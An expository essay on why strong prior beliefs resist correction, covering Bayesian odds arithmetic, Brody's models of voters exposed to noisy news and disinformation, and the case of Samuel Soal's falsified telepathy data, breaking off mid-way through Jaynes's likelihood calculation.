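# How a strong prior belief resists correction

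## How prior belief and evidence combine

Belief persistence is the survival of a belief, at or near full strength, after the believer has received evidence against it. Psychologists study how it happens, and epistemologists, the philosophers who ask what people ought to believe, argue over when it is a fault. It occurs in cases as different as Samuel Soal's telepathy experiments, the satellite readings of the Antarctic ozone hole, the Allied deception over the Pas de Calais in 1944, and an ordinary fear of dogs. Stubbornness explains some of these cases. But a person can also start out nearly certain of something false, meet good evidence against it, reason exactly as probability theory prescribes, and remain nearly as certain as before. Simple arithmetic mostly explains how this can happen.

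### Priors, odds and the likelihood ratio

Beliefs come in degrees. Most people, for example, are surer that they are alive than that it will stay dry on Thursday. Bayesian epistemology, named after Thomas Bayes, whose paper was published in 1763, represents these degrees as probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists two core requirements. First, a person's probabilities must be consistent, so that the probabilities of a claim and its denial sum to 1. Second, when evidence arrives, the person must drop every possibility it rules out and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

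A person's *prior* is the probability they give a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and their *posterior* is the probability they give it after taking that evidence into account. The posterior then becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. A prior may rest on thirty years of careful observation or on very little, so calling a belief a prior does not imply that it is prejudiced.

The sums are easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 99 per cent is odds of 99 to 1, 50 per cent is even odds, and 10 per cent is 1 to 9. In this form Bayes's rule is a single multiplication:

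new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule takes two lines to derive. The posterior of a claim equals its prior, times the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Write the same equation for the claim's denial, divide one by the other, and the overall probability of the evidence cancels:

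P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

Here H is the claim, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". *Contrary evidence* is evidence that is more probable if the claim is false than if it is true, which makes the ratio smaller than 1. Even an observation that the claim makes very improbable is not evidence against the claim if the rival hypothesis makes the observation just as improbable.

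Alan Turing used this ratio in his wartime codebreaking. He preferred to work with its logarithm, as his former assistant, the statistician I. J. Good (1979), recalled in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each independent piece of evidence has a weight that is added to or subtracted from the total. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, gives the rule as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds". Log-odds here means the natural logarithm of the odds, which is zero at even odds, about 4.6 at 99 to 1, and about −4.6 at 1 to 99. Turing measured the weights in decibans, and one deciban corresponds to a likelihood ratio of roughly 5 to 4. Good thought that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in the weight of evidence that people can perceive intuitively.

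### Ninety-nine to one

Suppose someone believes a false claim at odds of 99 to 1, then receives several reports, each three times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true. The first report divides the odds by three, to 33 to 1, which lowers the person's confidence from 99 to 97 per cent. An observer would think the person had ignored respectable evidence. Someone who began at even odds would have dropped from 50 to 25 per cent after the same report.

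| Contrary reports received | Prior at even odds | Prior at 99 to 1 | Prior at 9,999 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 25% | 97% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 4% | 79% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 1% | 55% | 99.2% |
| 5 | under 1% | 29% | 97.6% |
| 8 | under 1% | 1% | 60% |
| 9 | under 1% | under 1% | 34% |

Yet both people's log-odds fell by the same amount, 1.1. The change looks tiny in one case and large in the other only because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. For the same reason, the person who starts at 99 per cent seems to change their mind slowly at first and then quickly. The first two reports lower their confidence by seven percentage points, and the next three lower it by more than sixty. An experimenter would therefore judge this person stubborn after two reports and persuaded after five, even though the person followed the same rule throughout.

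The 9,999 to 1 believer needs nine reports to fall below even odds, while the 99 to 1 believer needs five. Making the prior odds a hundred times stronger therefore adds about four reports, and another hundredfold increase, to 999,999 to 1, adds about four more. The number needed is the logarithm of the prior odds divided by the logarithm of the strength of each report, so it grows slowly as the prior odds increase. Under these conditions a strong prior delays correction but does not block it. The one exception is a prior of exactly 100 per cent, which gives the alternative a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by the strength of any report still gives zero.

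The example assumes that the reports are independent, meaning that, given whether the claim is true, one report makes the next no more or less probable. Five newspapers that print the same agency story amount to one report. The example also assumes that every report points the right way, but some real reports are wrong. If each is right three times in four, a quarter of them will support the false claim and cancel some of the others, and the believer at 99 to 1 will need ten reports on average, instead of five, to fall below even odds. Errors of this kind mainly delay the correction. Turing noticed that the expected weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is never negative, so a person who keeps collecting evidence should, on average, drift towards the truth.

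That result depends on the premise that a person assigns the right likelihood ratio to each report. Most of what follows concerns people who assign the wrong one, or who have reason to think the ratio is close to 1.

### Three routes from delay to something worse

A delay in correcting a belief can become something worse if each report is weak evidence, if the believer blames the report on a fault in its source, or if the belief changes what the believer perceives or records.

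Evidence is usually weak because of *noise*, the part of an observation that does not depend on whether the claim is true. Brody (2021), in *Noise, fake news, and tenacious Bayesians*, treats an observation as the truth plus noise. Suppose the truth is either 0 or 1, the noise is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the reading is 0.73. The noise was then 0.73 if the truth is 0, or −0.27 if the truth is 1. Noise of −0.27 is about 314 times as probable as noise of 0.73, so this one reading would lower a person's confidence that the truth is 0 from 99 per cent to 24 per cent. If the standard deviation is 1 instead, the ratio is only 1.26, and the person's confidence falls only to 98.7 per cent.

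In the noisy case the reasoning is still sound, but changing the belief takes many more reports. At a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the 99 to 1 believer needs 49 contrary reports to fall below even odds, and at 1.01 needs 462. The election, the investment or the believer's life may be over before then. A ratio of 1.1 is also less than half a deciban, which if Good was right is too small for unaided judgement to register. A person may therefore give each of the 49 reports no weight, and these fairly small errors can turn a long delay into a permanent one.

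Blaming the source works differently, and it can protect a belief from strong reports as well as weak ones. *Discounting* evidence means giving it less weight because its source may be faulty or dishonest. Suppose the believer at 99 to 1 thinks a source is equally likely to be honest or hostile. An honest source speaks against the claim three-quarters of the time if the claim is false and one-quarter of the time if it is true. A hostile source always speaks against it. One contrary report then counts against the claim by a factor of 1.4, compared with 3 from a source known to be honest. Two reports from the same source have a combined factor of 1.47. The factor then falls to 1.31 after four reports and 1.06 after ten, because an honest source would probably have said something in the claim's favour by then, while a hostile source would not. The believer's confidence never drops below 98.5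 per cent, and after ten contrary reports it is back up to 98.9.

Every step of that calculation obeys Bayes's rule, but the reports are no longer independent. They share a source that may be dishonest, and the believer judges its honesty partly by their opinion of the claim. A single contrary report raises this believer's probability that the source is hostile from 50 to 80 per cent, while someone equally sure that the claim is false would go only to 57. Real people seem to do something similar. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people judge a source's reliability partly by how expected its message is. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, use a Bayesian model to show that two people who start with different views of their sources' reliability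 can move further apart on the same evidence, even if neither lets an opinion of the claim affect how they read the evidence. Fourteen separate sources, each under the same suspicion and each reporting once, would bring the believer's confidence in the claim below 50 per cent, provided the believer does not suspect them all of working together.

In the remaining case, the person misperceives some of the evidence. Rabin and Schrag's *First Impressions Matter* (1999) sets out the standard model. Their reasoner applies Bayes's rule correctly to each signal as perceived, but sometimes unknowingly misreads a signal against the currently favoured hypothesis as support for it. If signals are right 75 per cent of the time, the critical rate of misreading is one in three. Below that rate, the person eventually comes to believe the truth, but slowly. If the believer at 99 to 1 misreads 30 per cent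 of contrary signals, it takes a hundred signals on average to bring that person below even odds, compared with ten for someone who misreads none. Above the critical rate, someone who believes the false claim perceives more signals for it than against it, so further evidence tends to strengthen the false belief. At a misreading rate of one half, Rabin and Schrag's formula gives the same believer about an 8 per cent chance of ever falling below even odds. At that rate, even a person who starts with no opinion has a 13 per cent chance of ending up certain of the wrong answer.

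Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, suggest that people interpret an ambiguous signal when they receive it, then remember the interpretation and forget the ambiguity. Someone who leans towards hypothesis A might receive eight signals, of which two favour A, three favour B and three could favour either. They sensibly read the ambiguous three as favouring A, and so remember five signals for A and three for B. This leads to *double counting*, because they use their prior once to interpret the signals and again when they combine it with the signals they remember. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher, who may fairly use what she knows of two pupils to interpret their unclear exam answers, but may not then treat the resulting marks as fresh evidence of which pupil is abler.

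Fryer and colleagues also tested for the effect online, asking more than 600 people to read research summaries and rate which way each one pointed. Ratings correlated with prior beliefs at about 0.1. That is a real but modest slant, and it is little evidence of whether people ordinarily misread anywhere near one summary in three.

### Calling persistence reasonable

Calling someone unreasonable for keeping a belief despite good contrary evidence can mean several things. One is that their confidence changed too little. The believer who goes from 99 to 97 per cent after one report is not unreasonable in this sense, since 97 is the right answer. Brody concludes more generally that people who hardly change their minds may be acting rationally, given very skewed priors.

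That shifts the complaint to the prior, and Bayesians disagree about which priors are acceptable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, even one that gives odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a falsehood. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which means roughly spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to, so they would require a reason for the 99 to 1 prior. Schwarz (2025) complicates this requirement in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, arguing that rational belief need not be proportioned to the evidence a person has now, so someone may properly keep a belief after forgetting its original grounds.

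The complaint may also be about how the person treated the evidence. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly imagines Cebes, one of Socrates' companions, facing an argument for a conclusion he rejects. Cebes might reason that because the conclusion is false, the argument must have a flaw somewhere. Or his disbelief might make him look harder and find the flaw. He keeps his view either way, but Kelly accepts only the second response as generally legitimate, because there Cebes rejects the argument for its flaw, and his disbelief only led him to find it. Kelly's test is that the order in which evidence arrives should make no difference to what it is reasonable to believe. Multiplying odds passes this test, since dividing 99 by 3 and then by 5 gives the same result as dividing by 5 and then by 3, but dismissing later evidence because of earlier evidence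 does not.

Kelly grants that people who unknowingly examine unwelcome evidence more closely may end up with reasonable beliefs, but holds that anyone who knows they do this should lower their confidence in the beliefs it has protected. Fatollahi (2022), in *Conservative Treatment of Evidence*, thinks this worry is largely unwarranted. Fatollahi argues that it can be sensible to set aside a weak report against a highly probable belief without examining it, because time is short, purported evidence is plentiful, and the report would change little even if it proved sound. The table supports this for a single report, which lowers the 99 per cent believer's confidence by two points, but gives less support to setting aside five in a row, one at a time, for the same reason. Fatollahi replies that people can set evidence aside without forgetting it, and that the practice is more worrying when they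 do forget.

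## A simulated voter who is 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer

In a 2022 paper, Brody, a mathematician at the University of Surrey, asks how a rational voter would respond to a stream of unreliable news. The paper introduces the *tenacious Bayesian*, a reasoner who follows Bayes's rule but whose beliefs still hardly change because the prior is so lopsided. Brody's example is the Americans who went on believing that the 2020 presidential election was rigged. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows that the false belief fades much sooner than one of Brody's own formulas suggests.

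### One reading

The voter must choose between two candidates, numbered 0 and 1, and does not know that candidate 1 is the right choice. News reaches the voter as a number equal to the right answer, 1, plus noise. The number stands for how strongly an article or a neighbour's remark points towards one candidate, and the noise covers honest mistakes, speculation and the voter's own misreadings.

If the noise is normally distributed, one reading shifts the log-odds in favour of candidate 1 by a simple amount:

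change in log-odds = (reading − ½) / (standard deviation of the noise)²

A reading of 0.73 with noise of 0.2 gives a change of 5.75, which makes a voter who began undecided 99.7 per cent sure of the right answer.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the voter begins 99 per cent sure of candidate 0, the log-odds change by only 0.92, a factor of 2.5. The odds on the wrong candidate fall from 99:1 to about 39:1, so the voter is still 97.5 per cent sure that the answer is 0 and that the whole 0.73 was noise. This is a reasonable belief. If the answer is 0, the noise was one and a half standard deviations above its average, and if the answer is 1, it was half a standard deviation below. Both are ordinary events, so the voter's conclusion depends mostly on the prior.

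Brody models disinformation as a bias in the noise that the voter does not know about. He lowers the first reading, which has noise of 0.2, by 0.093. The undecided voter's probability for the wrong candidate rises only from 0.3 to 3 per cent, which would not change a vote. The same bias matters far more to a voter who began 99 per cent sure of the wrong candidate. The unbiased reading would have lowered that voter's probability to 24 per cent, but the biased one lowers it only to 76 per cent.

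### Readings that keep coming

A real voter gets news every day, so Brody lets the readings accumulate:

total after t years = s × answer × t + accumulated noise

Here s is the rate at which reliable information arrives (Brody writes it as sigma). The accumulated noise is a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose standard deviation after t years is the square root of t. At s = 1, a full year of news is worth one reading with noise of 1. The voter's log-odds then follow a standard formula from signal processing, which Brody and Meier (2018), in *How to model fake news*, had already applied to elections:

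log-odds for candidate 1 = starting log-odds + s × total − s²t/2

Brody ran the model at s = 1 with candidate 1 secretly fixed as the right answer. Four simulated voters started 99 per cent sure of candidate 0. After two years, three had hardly changed their minds, while unusually large noise had moved the fourth towards the truth. The views of voters who started at 80 per cent fluctuated much more on the same flow of information.

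According to the formula, the median voter who began 99 per cent sure of the wrong candidate is still 97 per cent sure after two years, and only about one in 200 of these voters favours the right candidate. The median voter who began at 80 per cent is down to 60 per cent, and 39 in 100 of that group now favour the right candidate.

### How long the error lasts

If the right answer is 1, the total averages st. Put that into the formula and the voter's log-odds for the truth become

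starting log-odds + s²t/2 + s × accumulated noise

The noise averages zero, so the log-odds of the truth rise by s²/2 a year on average. A voter who is 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer starts at −4.6. If s = 1, the log-odds rise by half a unit a year, and the voter reaches even odds after about nine years. A voter who is 80 per cent sure starts at −1.4 and takes 2.8 years. In general, the time is twice the logarithm of the prior odds against the truth, divided by s². Halving s makes it four times as long, so the first voter would take 37 years.

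Individual voters vary widely around these averages. After nine years, about one in six of those who began at 99 per cent is still more than 95 per cent sure of the wrong candidate, and another one in six is more than 95 per cent sure of the right one. Most voters won't get nine years of relevant news, because little of it arrives after the election. As Brody points out, voters often never learn how the losing candidate would have governed.

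Brody's paper gives a different timescale, 1/(s²V), where V is the variance of the voter's belief, equal to the product of the probabilities the voter assigns to the two candidates. For the 99 per cent voter, V is 0.0099 and the timescale is about 100 years.

| Prior on the wrong candidate | Average time to even odds, s = 1 | Brody's timescale, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8 years | 6 years |
| 99% | 9.2 years | 101 years |
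| 99.99% | 18.4 years | about 10,000 years |

The two columns measure different things. Brody's timescale is how long uncertainty takes to shrink by a sizeable fraction, averaged over what the voter expects to happen. This voter is 99 per cent confident that candidate 0 is right and that the news will bear this out. Brody (2025), in *Mathematical Politics*, shows that such a voter expects their probability next year to be, on average, what it is today. Their uncertainty is already small, and it shrinks by only about 1 per cent of itself in the first year, which is why the timescale is a century.

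But the voter is wrong, and the readings come in higher than they expect. An onlooker who knew the right answer would see the log-odds climb by half a unit a year from the start. A stronger prior adds to the distance the log-odds must cover but doesn't slow them down, so raising the prior odds a hundredfold only doubles the wait, from nine years to eighteen. Brody describes near-certainty as a trap, or an attractor, from which a mistaken reasoner escapes with difficulty, but there is no trap on the log-odds scale.

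### How much disinformation keeps it alive

Suppose that someone adds a steady bias towards candidate 0, of strength m a year, and the voter does not know. The total now grows by s − m a year instead of s, and the log-odds for the truth change on average by

s²/2 − s × m

a year. Brody (2026), in *A game of information*, has the same shift, s × m a year, in a model of two rival campaigns. To hold the average voter at even odds or worse for T years, the bias must at least cancel whatever part of the climb the prior does not absorb:

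m = s/2 − (logarithm of the prior odds) / (s × T)

At s = 1 over ten years, a prior of 99 per cent offsets 4.6 of the five units of climb, and a bias of 0.04 offsets the rest. The bias needed is 0.36 for a voter who starts 80 per cent sure and 0.50 for one who starts at even odds.

| How long the error must last | Starting at 99% | Starting at 80% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | none | 0.22 | 0.50 |
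| 10 years | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 20 years | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 50 years | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Without limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Brody writes that a high prior on a falsehood needs no great amount of disinformation to maintain it. This is true over ten years, where the first and last columns differ by a factor of twelve, but not over unlimited time, because the prior is fixed while the evidence against it keeps accumulating. At the threshold of 0.50, disinformation cancels half of the true signal, which arrives at rate 1. The readings then lie exactly midway between what a voter would see if candidate 0 were right and what they would see if candidate 1 were, so they favour neither.

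Brody's condition is that disinformation suffices if it is stronger than the rate of true information, which means a strength above 1 in these units. In the long run, anything above half that strength is enough. At a strength of 1, the false signal cancels the true one completely, and the voter sees exactly the news they would have seen if candidate 0 were the better choice.

A bias of 0.04 leaves the median voter at even odds after ten years, but the strong prior accounts for nearly all of this. With no disinformation, 45 per cent of voters who began 99 per cent sure of the wrong candidate would still favour that candidate after ten years, and the bias raises that share to 50 per cent. To have nine in ten of these voters still on the wrong side after ten years, a propagandist would need a bias of about 0.45, or 0.77 if the voters began 80 per cent sure.

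All this assumes a voter who does not know that the bias exists. As Brody and Meier stress, any amount of unbiased noise can only delay voters in learning the truth, whereas an undetected bias can prevent them from learning it. In one of their simulated elections, with repeated false stories that each faded over time, the rightful loser won in about 30 per cent of 100,000 runs. They also simulated voters who knew that false stories might be circulating but not when they had appeared. These voters overcorrected before any false story came out, then removed most of its effect once it did.

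Brody acknowledges that such wariness also shields people from the truth if they expect true reports to be fake. In the model, a voter who wrongly subtracts a bias of 0.50 from honest news at s = 1 will stay put for ever, because the arithmetic is the same as if the news had contained that bias in the other direction and the voter had not corrected for it.

An honest source can sometimes make disinformation backfire instead of merely cancelling it. Brody and Yuasa (2025), in *How fake news can turn against its spreader*, consider a reader of two sources whose noise is positively correlated, perhaps because both pick up the same rumours. If the honest source is strong enough, the reader takes the false source's oddly high figure as a sign of high noise, infers that the honest source's noise was high too, and lowers their estimate, the opposite of the intended effect. With a correlation of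 0.5, this happens when the honest source is more than twice as strong as the false one.

That does not help people who read only the false source, as Brody and Yuasa say. No single source controls the correlation, either. A spreader who foresees the reversal can also exploit it. In *A game of information*, Brody finds that the spreader's best disinformation strategy in those conditions is to lie in the opposite direction.

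### Two voters who are both wrong

Brody next gives two voters the same news about five alternatives. One puts 96 per cent on the second alternative, the other puts 96 per cent on the third, and each spreads the remaining 4 per cent evenly. The right answer is the fourth. Brody measures their disagreement as the angle between their sets of probabilities (after taking square roots), scaled so that 0 means identical views and 1 means no overlap. Their disagreement starts at 0.855.

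At s = 0.2 the disagreement tended to grow slightly. Brody reports that the upward trend lasted some 40 years in about half the runs, and that the gap typically halved only after about a century. At s = 2.2 the gap halved within two years. The average gap still shrinks throughout, because the occasional falls are larger than the frequent small rises. Brody concludes that two people can move apart on the same evidence without breaking Bayes's rule, contrary to what many psychologists had supposed.

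The two voters' beliefs overlap at first partly because both give 1 per cent to each of the outlying alternatives, the first and fifth. Evidence that ruled these out would raise the gap from 0.855 to 0.865 without making either voter more hostile to the other's favourite. People usually mean something stronger by polarization, that one person moves down a scale while the other moves up.

Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, explains that this stronger kind of polarization is impossible on a single scale but possible across several issues. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff had proved that when two Bayesians see the same public signal, and agree on how probable it is under each possibility, it cannot move the lower believer's probabilities down the scale and the higher believer's up. In Danenberg's example with two issues, one person thinks the liberal policy is probably right on the economy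 and on immigration, at 62.5 per cent each, and another gives it 37.5 per cent on both. They then learn only that the liberal policy is right on both issues or on neither. The first person rises to 75 per cent on each issue and the second falls to 25 per cent. Brody's simulation has one issue, so it shows slow convergence with detours, and it would be a stretch to call those detours polarization in the ordinary sense.

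### Ruling the truth out altogether

A voter who gives the truth a probability of exactly zero can never learn it. With two candidates, the voter stays certain of the wrong one. With three or more, Brody's simulation produces a stranger result.

The alternatives are 1, 2 and 3, the truth is 2, and s = 2. Voters who start with 10 per cent probability on the truth and 45 per cent on each error soon lean towards one of the errors, but all reach 2 in the end. Voters who start with zero probability on the truth and 50 per cent on each error quickly become confident of 1 or 3, stay there for a while, then switch to the other, and never settle. According to Brody, this happens because reality keeps contradicting whichever error the voter has adopted.

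The formula shows why confidence and instability go together. When the truth lies midway between two errors, the evidence on average favours neither, and the log-odds between them follow a pure random walk. At s = 2, this walk has a standard deviation of 4 after one year, and nearly three in five of these voters are then more than 90 per cent sure of one error. After four years, nearly four in five are. This kind of random walk always returns to zero eventually, so every one of these voters will change their mind.

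The hopping depends on that symmetry. If the truth is 3 and the voter allows only 2 and 5, the evidence steadily favours 2, and the voter settles on it permanently. A false belief can therefore be stable under truthful evidence if it is the closest to the truth of the alternatives the voter will consider. In Brody's later simulation in *Mathematical Politics*, with six alternatives and 3 as the truth, the voter hops between 2 and 4, the two nearest errors. Brody suggests there that it might help to distinguish a liar, who has ruled out admitting the truth, from someone honestly mistaken, who gives the truth a tiny but nonzero probability. Brody had earlier called it an open question whether the model describes such liars.

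### Shaking the belief loose with noise

Facts are slow to correct a voter who is 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer, so Brody proposes confusing the voter first. The idea comes from physics. The atoms in a metal or a magnet can get stuck in a poor arrangement, and heating the material and then cooling it slowly gives them a chance to find a better one. The equivalent for beliefs is to raise the level of noise without telling anyone, then gradually remove it.

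The secrecy matters because a reader who knows that the noise has doubled gives each reading less weight and takes four times as long to reach the truth. A reader who does not know gives each reading the same weight as before, so the belief moves at the same average pace but swings much more. Brody simulated this with voters who were 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer and s = 1, and found that quadrupling the noise gave them about a 15 per cent chance of escaping the false belief early. The formula gives the same figure after one year. Without the extra noise, the chance of being past even odds by then is about one in 50,000.

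Noise has no preferred direction, as Brody says, so it can also entrench the error. For every voter whom the noise carries past even odds in that first year, another moves just as far the other way, to odds of at least 3,600 to 1 against the truth. Once the noise stops, the second voter would need at least sixteen more years of honest news to return to even odds, compared with about eight for a voter not exposed to the noise.

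The noise also affects voters who are right. Among voters who began 99 per cent sure of the *right* candidate, the same treatment would leave about one in ten favouring the wrong one after a year. The proposal therefore makes sense only for a group known to be wrong, and whoever applied it would have to be sure of the truth and willing to deceive people about the quality of their news.

*Mathematical Politics* suggests another way to move a belief, which Brody thinks could work even on someone who is 100 per cent sure. The campaigner asks a question on another matter that changes how the person sees the original one, instead of arguing against the belief. The mathematics comes from quantum probability, in which answering one question can change the answer to another. Brody cites Brexit campaigners who asked voters whether they wanted more money for the National Health Service, but calls the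 example anecdotal.

### Choosing what to read

The simulated voters so far take whatever news arrives. People also choose their sources, and tend to prefer ones that agree with them. Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) use the same quantum mathematics in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* to argue that this preference can be the best strategy.

In the model, a person must decide between two hypotheses and can question any of a range of sources, each of which answers yes or no. Every source and hypothesis has a position, given as an angle. If a hypothesis is true, a source says yes with a probability equal to the squared cosine of half the angle between them, so a source close to the true hypothesis nearly always says yes. The person picks the source that minimises the chance of choosing the wrong hypothesis. When the two hypotheses seem equally likely, the best source is neutral.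 As confidence in one hypothesis grows, the best source moves steadily towards it.

As a result, the person needs to remember only the most recent answer, however many questions they have asked, because the strength of the belief depends on how many earlier answers there were, not on what they were. The chance of error also falls exponentially with the number of questions. The paper contrasts this with a single fixed source, where error falls slowly. Error from a fixed source also falls exponentially if the source discriminates at all, but at a lower rate.

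This strategy works well for the 99 per cent voter. With the two hypotheses 45 degrees apart, as in the paper's main example, the formulas imply that someone 99 per cent sure of the wrong one has about a 15 per cent chance of becoming 99 per cent sure of the right one after a single answer. The chance of having switched is 55 per cent after five answers and 80 per cent after ten. The chosen source almost never says no if the favoured hypothesis is true, but says no about 15 per cent of the time if the rival is true, so a single no is enough to reverse the belief. The person is consulting a source they expect to agree with them, but this tests the belief severely, which is not what people usually mean by confirmation bias.

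The argument needs sources that have no joint probability distribution, meaning that no single set of probabilities covers all their answers together. In practice, according to the paper, the order in which a person consults two sources then affects their final belief. This fails Kelly's test of reasonable belief, which requires that order make no difference. According to the paper, people do show such order effects, and no quantum physics in the brain is required, but it offers only a thought experiment on whether minds work the way the model needs.

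The result also weakens when there are few sources to choose from. In one example, a person is 70 per cent sure of a hypothesis and can choose between only two newspapers. The newspaper closer to that hypothesis is better for someone who must decide at once, because it gives a lower chance of error, 27 per cent against 30. The one closer to the rival hypothesis is better for someone who wants to learn the most, because it gives nearly twice as much information.

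The voter's recovery depends on the sources being honest. Brody and colleagues assume that each source carries a real signal and unbiased noise, which they think is reasonable in physical science but not always in social life. In the model, even the friendliest source sometimes reports no when the favoured hypothesis is false, and the voter needs those reports to correct the mistake. If a newspaper reported yes whatever the truth, the same preference for friendly sources would keep the voter at 99 per cent indefinitely.

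## Samuel Soal's telepathy experiments

Scientists who read Samuel Soal's reports of telepathy in the 1950s could not dismiss them as noise, as Brody's voter does with unwelcome news, because the scores were far too high to be luck. Many still didn't believe in telepathy and supposed that somebody had cheated. They turned out to be right about Soal, but they would have reasoned the same way if telepathy had been real.

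### Guessing cards

Soal (1889–1975) taught mathematics at Queen Mary College in London. In the 1930s he tried to repeat the work of J. B. Rhine, a psychologist at Duke University whose subjects seemed to guess hidden cards correctly more often than chance would predict. Rhine called this ability extrasensory perception, or ESP. Soal collected more than 120,000 guesses and found no sign of it. According to Scott's *S.G. Soal* (1988), he openly scorned Rhine until a colleague urged him to score the old guesses against the cards just before and just after the intended one. By this count, two people, Basil Shackleton and Gloria Stewart, did far better than chance. Anyone who searches old data for patterns will find some by luck, but Soal then ran new tests on both people. Diaconis (1978) judged that the design and evaluation of these later experiments followed familiar scientific practice.

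The Shackleton tests ran from 1941 to 1943, and the Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* describes the routine. An experimenter with a list of random digits from 1 to 5 sat across a table from the "agent", the person whose thoughts Shackleton was supposed to read. A screen stood between them, and the experimenter held up each digit at a small opening in it. The agent had a row of five animal pictures in an order that only she knew, and the digit indicated which picture was the target. Shackleton, in the next room, wrote down his guess as a letter. After fifty guesses the experimenters converted the letters into digits and counted the hits, with one in five expected by chance. Witnesses attended, and a handwritten copy of each session's score sheets went by post to the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad.

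Soal then tested Stewart over five years with a new co-worker, his former student Frederick Bateman, saying he preferred "an atmosphere free from suspicion". Their book, *Modern Experiments in Telepathy*, came out in 1954. The usual figures for Stewart are 9,410 correct guesses in 37,100, where chance predicts 7,420 with a standard deviation of 77. (The Psi Encyclopedia gives just over 33,000 guesses, with the same success rate of about 25 per cent.) She made only about one more correct guess in every nineteen than chance predicts, but over 37,100 guesses this put her 25.8 standard deviations above chance.

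### Price and Hume

In August 1955 George Price, a research associate in medicine at the University of Minnesota, attacked this work in the journal *Science*. Price had believed in ESP until he read the Scottish philosopher David Hume on miracles. Hume held that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless the falsehood of the testimony would be even more miraculous. In terms of odds, someone may report a miracle because it happened or because they are lying or mistaken. If the report is equally probable either way, then

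odds that it happened = prior probability of the miracle / prior probability of a false report

and Hume's rule is to believe the report only when this fraction is greater than 1.

*HUME, Paradigms, and the Debate on Psi* (Williams, 2023) quotes Price's remark that almost the only defence left to the sceptical scientist was "ignorance". Price thought that errors and unintended clues explained most positive results, but that Soal's were too good to explain this way, so readers had to choose between ESP and fraud. He chose fraud because he thought ESP conflicted with established science. He had no direct evidence against Soal, but he described procedures by which a cheat could have produced the same scores.

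Price also asked for one experiment that did not depend on what he called "faith in human honesty", held before a committee of twelve, most of them sceptics. Time's *Science Challenge to Psi* reported that Rhine responded by asking whether a hundred or more scientists would be so stupid as to take part in a gigantic hoax. In *Where Is the Definitive Experiment?*, Price (1956) replied that he had made no such accusation, since few experiments were good enough to leave ESP and fraud as the only explanations.

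The physicist P. W. Bridgman wrote that he would sooner doubt his understanding of probability than believe in ESP. Price pointed out that Soal had alternated runs in which the agent knew which cards she had with runs in which she did not. Scores were at chance whenever she did not know. A flaw in probability theory would have affected both kinds of run, but a cheat could have produced the difference between them.

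Seventeen years later, Price withdrew his criticism in a short letter, *Apology to Rhine and Soal* (1972). He wrote that correspondence with Rhine had convinced him that he had been "highly unfair" to Rhine, but said only that he suspected he had been similarly unfair to Soal. The letter contains no new evidence about Soal's experiments.

### The altered sheets

Some reasons to doubt Soal's data were already public. In 1956 Soal had admitted that he no longer had the original Shackleton records, which he said he had lost on a train. In 1960, under pressure, he published an old complaint by Gretl Albert, an agent at one Shackleton session, who said she had seen him changing 1s into 4s and 5s on the score sheets. Soal's collaborator K. M. Goldney had written a full report at the time of the complaint, but according to Scott, Soal had kept it out of print by threatening to sue for libel.

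Scott, a statistician, and P. Haskell tested the accusation in 1973. Someone who turns 1s into 4s and 5s to create hits will leave too few 1s in the list and too many hits on 4s and 5s. They found strong evidence of such changes in three of the forty Shackleton sittings, including the one where Albert was the agent, and the changes could account for all the apparent ESP in those three. Almost every parapsychologist who commented rejected the finding and reaffirmed their confidence in Soal.

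In 1978 the statistician Betty Markwick, working from the copies sent to Broad, found that Shackleton's target lists repeated runs of up to 25 digits. Some repeats contained an extra digit, and Shackleton's guess for that digit was nearly always a hit. Soal had probably left gaps, or digits that were easy to alter, and filled or altered them once he knew the guesses. After this, most parapsychologists accepted that Soal had cheated.

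All of this evidence came from Shackleton's tests, not Stewart's. Markwick and the researcher Donald West began examining Stewart's records in 2000 and published their results in 2018. They found that nearly all her guess sheets and most of the score sheets were copies. When Bateman was shown one of the copies during the inquiry, he said the signature in his name was forged. On the surviving original score sheets, some digits that produced hits differed from their neighbours in ink or alignment. Markwick thinks Soal swapped in false guess sheets during the sessions, with guesses chosen to match places in the target list that he could easily alter. No one can now say how many of the 9,410 hits were real. Markwick's explanation requires no accomplices, whereas Price, according to Scott, had imagined Soal working with two.

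### Three hypotheses

The physicist E. T. Jaynes analysed Stewart's score in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, part of the chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), which appeared fifteen years before the findings on her sheets. If chance and telepathy are the only possibilities, the score settles the matter. Call it telepathy if each of her guesses had a 25.36 per cent chance of success, and chance if each had 20 per cent. Then

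likelihood ratio = (0.2536 / 0.2)^9,410 × (0.7464 / 0.8)^27,690

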